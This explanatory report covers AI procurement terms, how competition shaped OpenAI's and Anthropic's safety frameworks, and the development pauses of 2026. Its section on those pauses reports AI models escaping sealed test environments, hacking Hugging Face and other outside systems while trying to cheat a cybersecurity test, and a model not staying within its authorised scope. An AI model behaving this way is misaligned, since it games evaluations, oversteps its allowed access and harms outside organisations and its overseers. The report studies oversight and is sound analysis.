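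An exclusion gives the buyer a reason to ask its supplier for a higher liability cap, or to wait, as Consolidated Edison threatened to do with its reactor. The Census figures show no sign of similar caution about AI, since use kept rising in the months after Verisk's exclusions became available. But many companies that use AI may have policies without the exclusion, or may use AI only for tasks that seem harmless.

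Regulators can require contract terms that buyers would not have obtained, or even requested, on their own. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial companies that buy digital services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the buyer and its regulators the right to inspect and audit the supplier and provide for an orderly exit. In the United States, a hospital that lets a supplier handle patient records on its behalf must sign a contract requiring the supplier to protect the data and report breaches. That rule deals with privacy, so it does not ensure that triage software gives sound advice.

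A legal requirement also strengthens a bank's negotiating position. Without one, a bank that wants an audit clause may give it up to get the product sooner. If the law forbids signing without the clause, the bank cannot make that concession, and it does not fall behind by insisting because its competitors are bound by the same rule. A supplier that refuses the clause loses the whole regulated market instead of one customer.

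### Companies that wait and companies that can leave

According to the Census Bureau, 78% of American firms were not using AI in July 2026. Garcia Luna reports that firms with no plans to use it most often said it did not apply to their business, while roughly 20% had safety concerns. Among the companies in Baslandze and colleagues' survey that had not invested in AI, 42% thought the technology was too immature. Tran reports that businesses in Montana and North Dakota expected AI use to fall over the following six months because more of them doubted that they would still be using it.

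Counting firms makes waiting to adopt AI look more common than it is among large employers, because a corner shop counts as much as a bank. TechInformed cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimate that 78% of the American labour force works for firms that have adopted AI. Estimates of adoption also differ because surveys ask different questions of different people, and some respondents may overstate their use to seem up to date.

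Companies that have adopted an AI tool can often still replace it. The software company that He and colleagues studied began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in July 2025 and had dropped its earlier tool, Cursor, by February 2026, while its output kept growing. A company that can replace its engineers' main AI tool in about seven months can credibly threaten to do so over a safety term, at least when a monthly or yearly subscription is about to expire. The threat is weaker once an agent has access to many of the company's other systems.

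In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could make its own with AI coding agents. Being able to build software gives a company a better alternative when it bargains with ordinary software suppliers, but makes it more dependent on whoever supplies the coding agents.

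## AI developers' safety pledges under competition

A company that relies on an AI model also relies on the precautions its developer took before release, which few customers can inspect. The largest developers describe these precautions in public safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves too dangerous. These frameworks are pledges rather than safety terms, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both added clauses that make some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

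### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model rated "Critical" creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified those safeguards.

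The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then relax its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

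OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards prevent less harm when a rival lacks them. Suppose criminals would carry out ten serious attacks a year with an unprotected OpenAI model. If no other model could help them, OpenAI's safeguards could prevent all ten. Once a rival sells an equally capable model without safeguards, most of the criminals can switch to it, and OpenAI's safeguards may prevent only one or two.

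The clause becomes more worrying if every developer adopts it. Suppose three developers have safeguards that rate 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. The first two could each lower theirs to just above 3, arguing that criminals already have the third model. If the third developer later improved its safeguards, the clause would not require the others to restore theirs. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, and there is no public sign that it has used it.

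Anthropic made a larger change. In its first policy, from 2023, it pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that pledge.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its pledge in anticipation of what rivals might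 do.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models. It roughly defines these as models that can fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

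Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still includes an appendix on competitors. Neither promise in the appendix applies if a careless competitor is close behind, so Anthropic is free to continue in that case. Several of the race models treat a close race as the most dangerous kind.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also gave the company credit for breaking its commitment openly instead of waiting to break it silently. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the institute's first reaction as "rather negative". It also notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. The company dropped a promise about models it had not yet built, and added a duty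 to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review of some of the reports.

Anthropic's argument depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. That may be true, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic resisted some commercial pressure, refusing that same week to drop its two contract bans for the Defense Department.

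### The pauses of 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off, and had entered outside organisations' systems.

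Both companies then stopped some of their work. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Developer | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July attack |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
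| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No release announced by 18 November |

The first pauses did not stop all development. OpenAI said on 1 September that it was continuing smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Anthropic at first presented itself as having less need to pause. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Twelve days later, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations as well as the riskier training.

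In a post published on 18 August, OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that cared only about speed would not have accepted the expense and delays without some other reason, such as fear of a second breach.

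OpenAI also slowed Astra, its next flagship model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing its own model over cyber risk. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that such restraint would last under commercial pressure. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, but limited access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

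The September pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but the pause began on 20 September, 11 days before it ended on 1 October.

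During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI itself. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier, and outsiders could not easily have checked when the pause began or how much work continued during it. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, did some independent testing and reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

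GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a planned release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited it as a model held back for more safety work, and said that new safety requirements were slowing releases in general.

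But on 5 November OpenAI still gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws and that OpenAI rates Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This does not necessarily break the 2025 framework, which allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. However, OpenAI sets that standard and decides whether it has met it, so its promise to halt is only as strict as the company wants it to be. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August.

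### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development of advanced models. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also let evaluators in, and said they would have "employee-like access".

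An evaluator who works inside an AI company can follow a model's training and question the staff, while one who tests the finished model can miss problems that the developer saw during training. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such arrangements might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo evaluates AI models, so it has an interest in how developers carry out these pledges.

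Anthropic's first choice of independent evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluations directly, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that anyone doing this work should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that will publish its risk assessments.

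The METR team has six people. Security specialist Jacob Krell objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he would rather have them there than not. Anthropic has begun to keep its pledge, but METR's reports will be better evidence than Anthropic's announcement of how much the team can see.

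OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models covertly work against their developers, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

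The evaluators' access is much narrower than an employee's. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

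The terms also give the evaluators some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

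Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion is hard to dispute, since ordinary employees can talk to their colleagues without permission. OpenAI may still widen the evaluators' access after this first phase.

Formal access will also reveal less if employees are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders have too little information to judge.

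### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, a board committee and an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it does not count as a safety term. Gan expects it to have little effect because it sets no limit on the speed of development.

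An agreement without penalties can still help if each company can see whether the others are complying. Companies can easily see whether a rival has appointed an auditor, but they can't easily tell how good the audit is. After the signing, it was still unsettled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to.

This vagueness may have made it easier for OpenAI to deliver less than Altman had promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge, and reads this as a retreat. An agreement among rivals can raise the standards of the least careful signatory, but a company that promised more can also use it as an excuse to do only what the group requires.

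On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that a company can delay a model without an agreement, but it provides little evidence about Amodei's worry, which is what happens when one company delays and its rivals do not.

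Both men also have commercial interests in the question. A coordinated slowdown could protect the leading companies, while a company that is behind needs to move faster than its rivals to catch up. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the companies' actions than to their recommendations, though they don't make either argument wrong.

### Competition, incidents or something else

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February, months before the public learned of the break-ins, so those incidents cannot explain the change. Competition is the most likely cause because Anthropic gave it as a reason, and companies usually prefer to give reasons that make them look better. Experience with the old policy may also have contributed. Anthropic wrote that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved "overly rigid", and it might have loosened them even without rivals.

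Incidents best explain the pauses. The September pause began on the day a model reached the internet, and OpenAI used the pause to repair the kind of weakness the model had exploited. Incidents explain the August pause less completely, because OpenAI said its measures that month were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable. OpenAI was also concerned about Astra's abilities, which was a separate reason for caution because Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

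Competition may have shortened the pauses, though it did not prevent them. One lasted only two weeks and the other 11 days, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the engineers wanted longer. A pause is also easier to accept when a rival is having similar trouble, as Anthropic was.

The evaluator pledges suggest that competition can sometimes strengthen safeguards. Altman matched Amodei's offer within a day, perhaps because refusing would have made OpenAI look less careful. Vaccine makers may have made their joint pledge in 2020 for a similar reason. Rivalry over reputation seems to affect whether companies make a pledge more than it affects the detailed terms, which fewer people notice. OpenAI's narrower terms are consistent with that.

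Expected regulation is harder to separate from the rest. California sued OpenAI over what the attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, in the same week that ITPro reported on the company's evaluators. OpenAI had already said in October that it was finalising the contracts, so the lawsuit did not start the programme. But a company that expects lawsuits or new laws has reason to act before they arrive. It may also want rules that bind its rivals. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards partly to solve collective action problems, which Anthropic also cited when it weakened its policy.

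A planned share sale could lead a company to release models sooner or to hold them back. Investors want growing revenue, which favours early releases, but another break-in could frighten them away. Share sales could therefore explain both the pauses and the quick return to training, but this explanation cannot be tested on companies that were planning sales while dealing with incidents. Meta offers a partial comparison because its shares have traded publicly since 2012. If Zuckerberg's account of the Muse delay is accurate, a company can hold back a model even when it has no planned share sale to protect.
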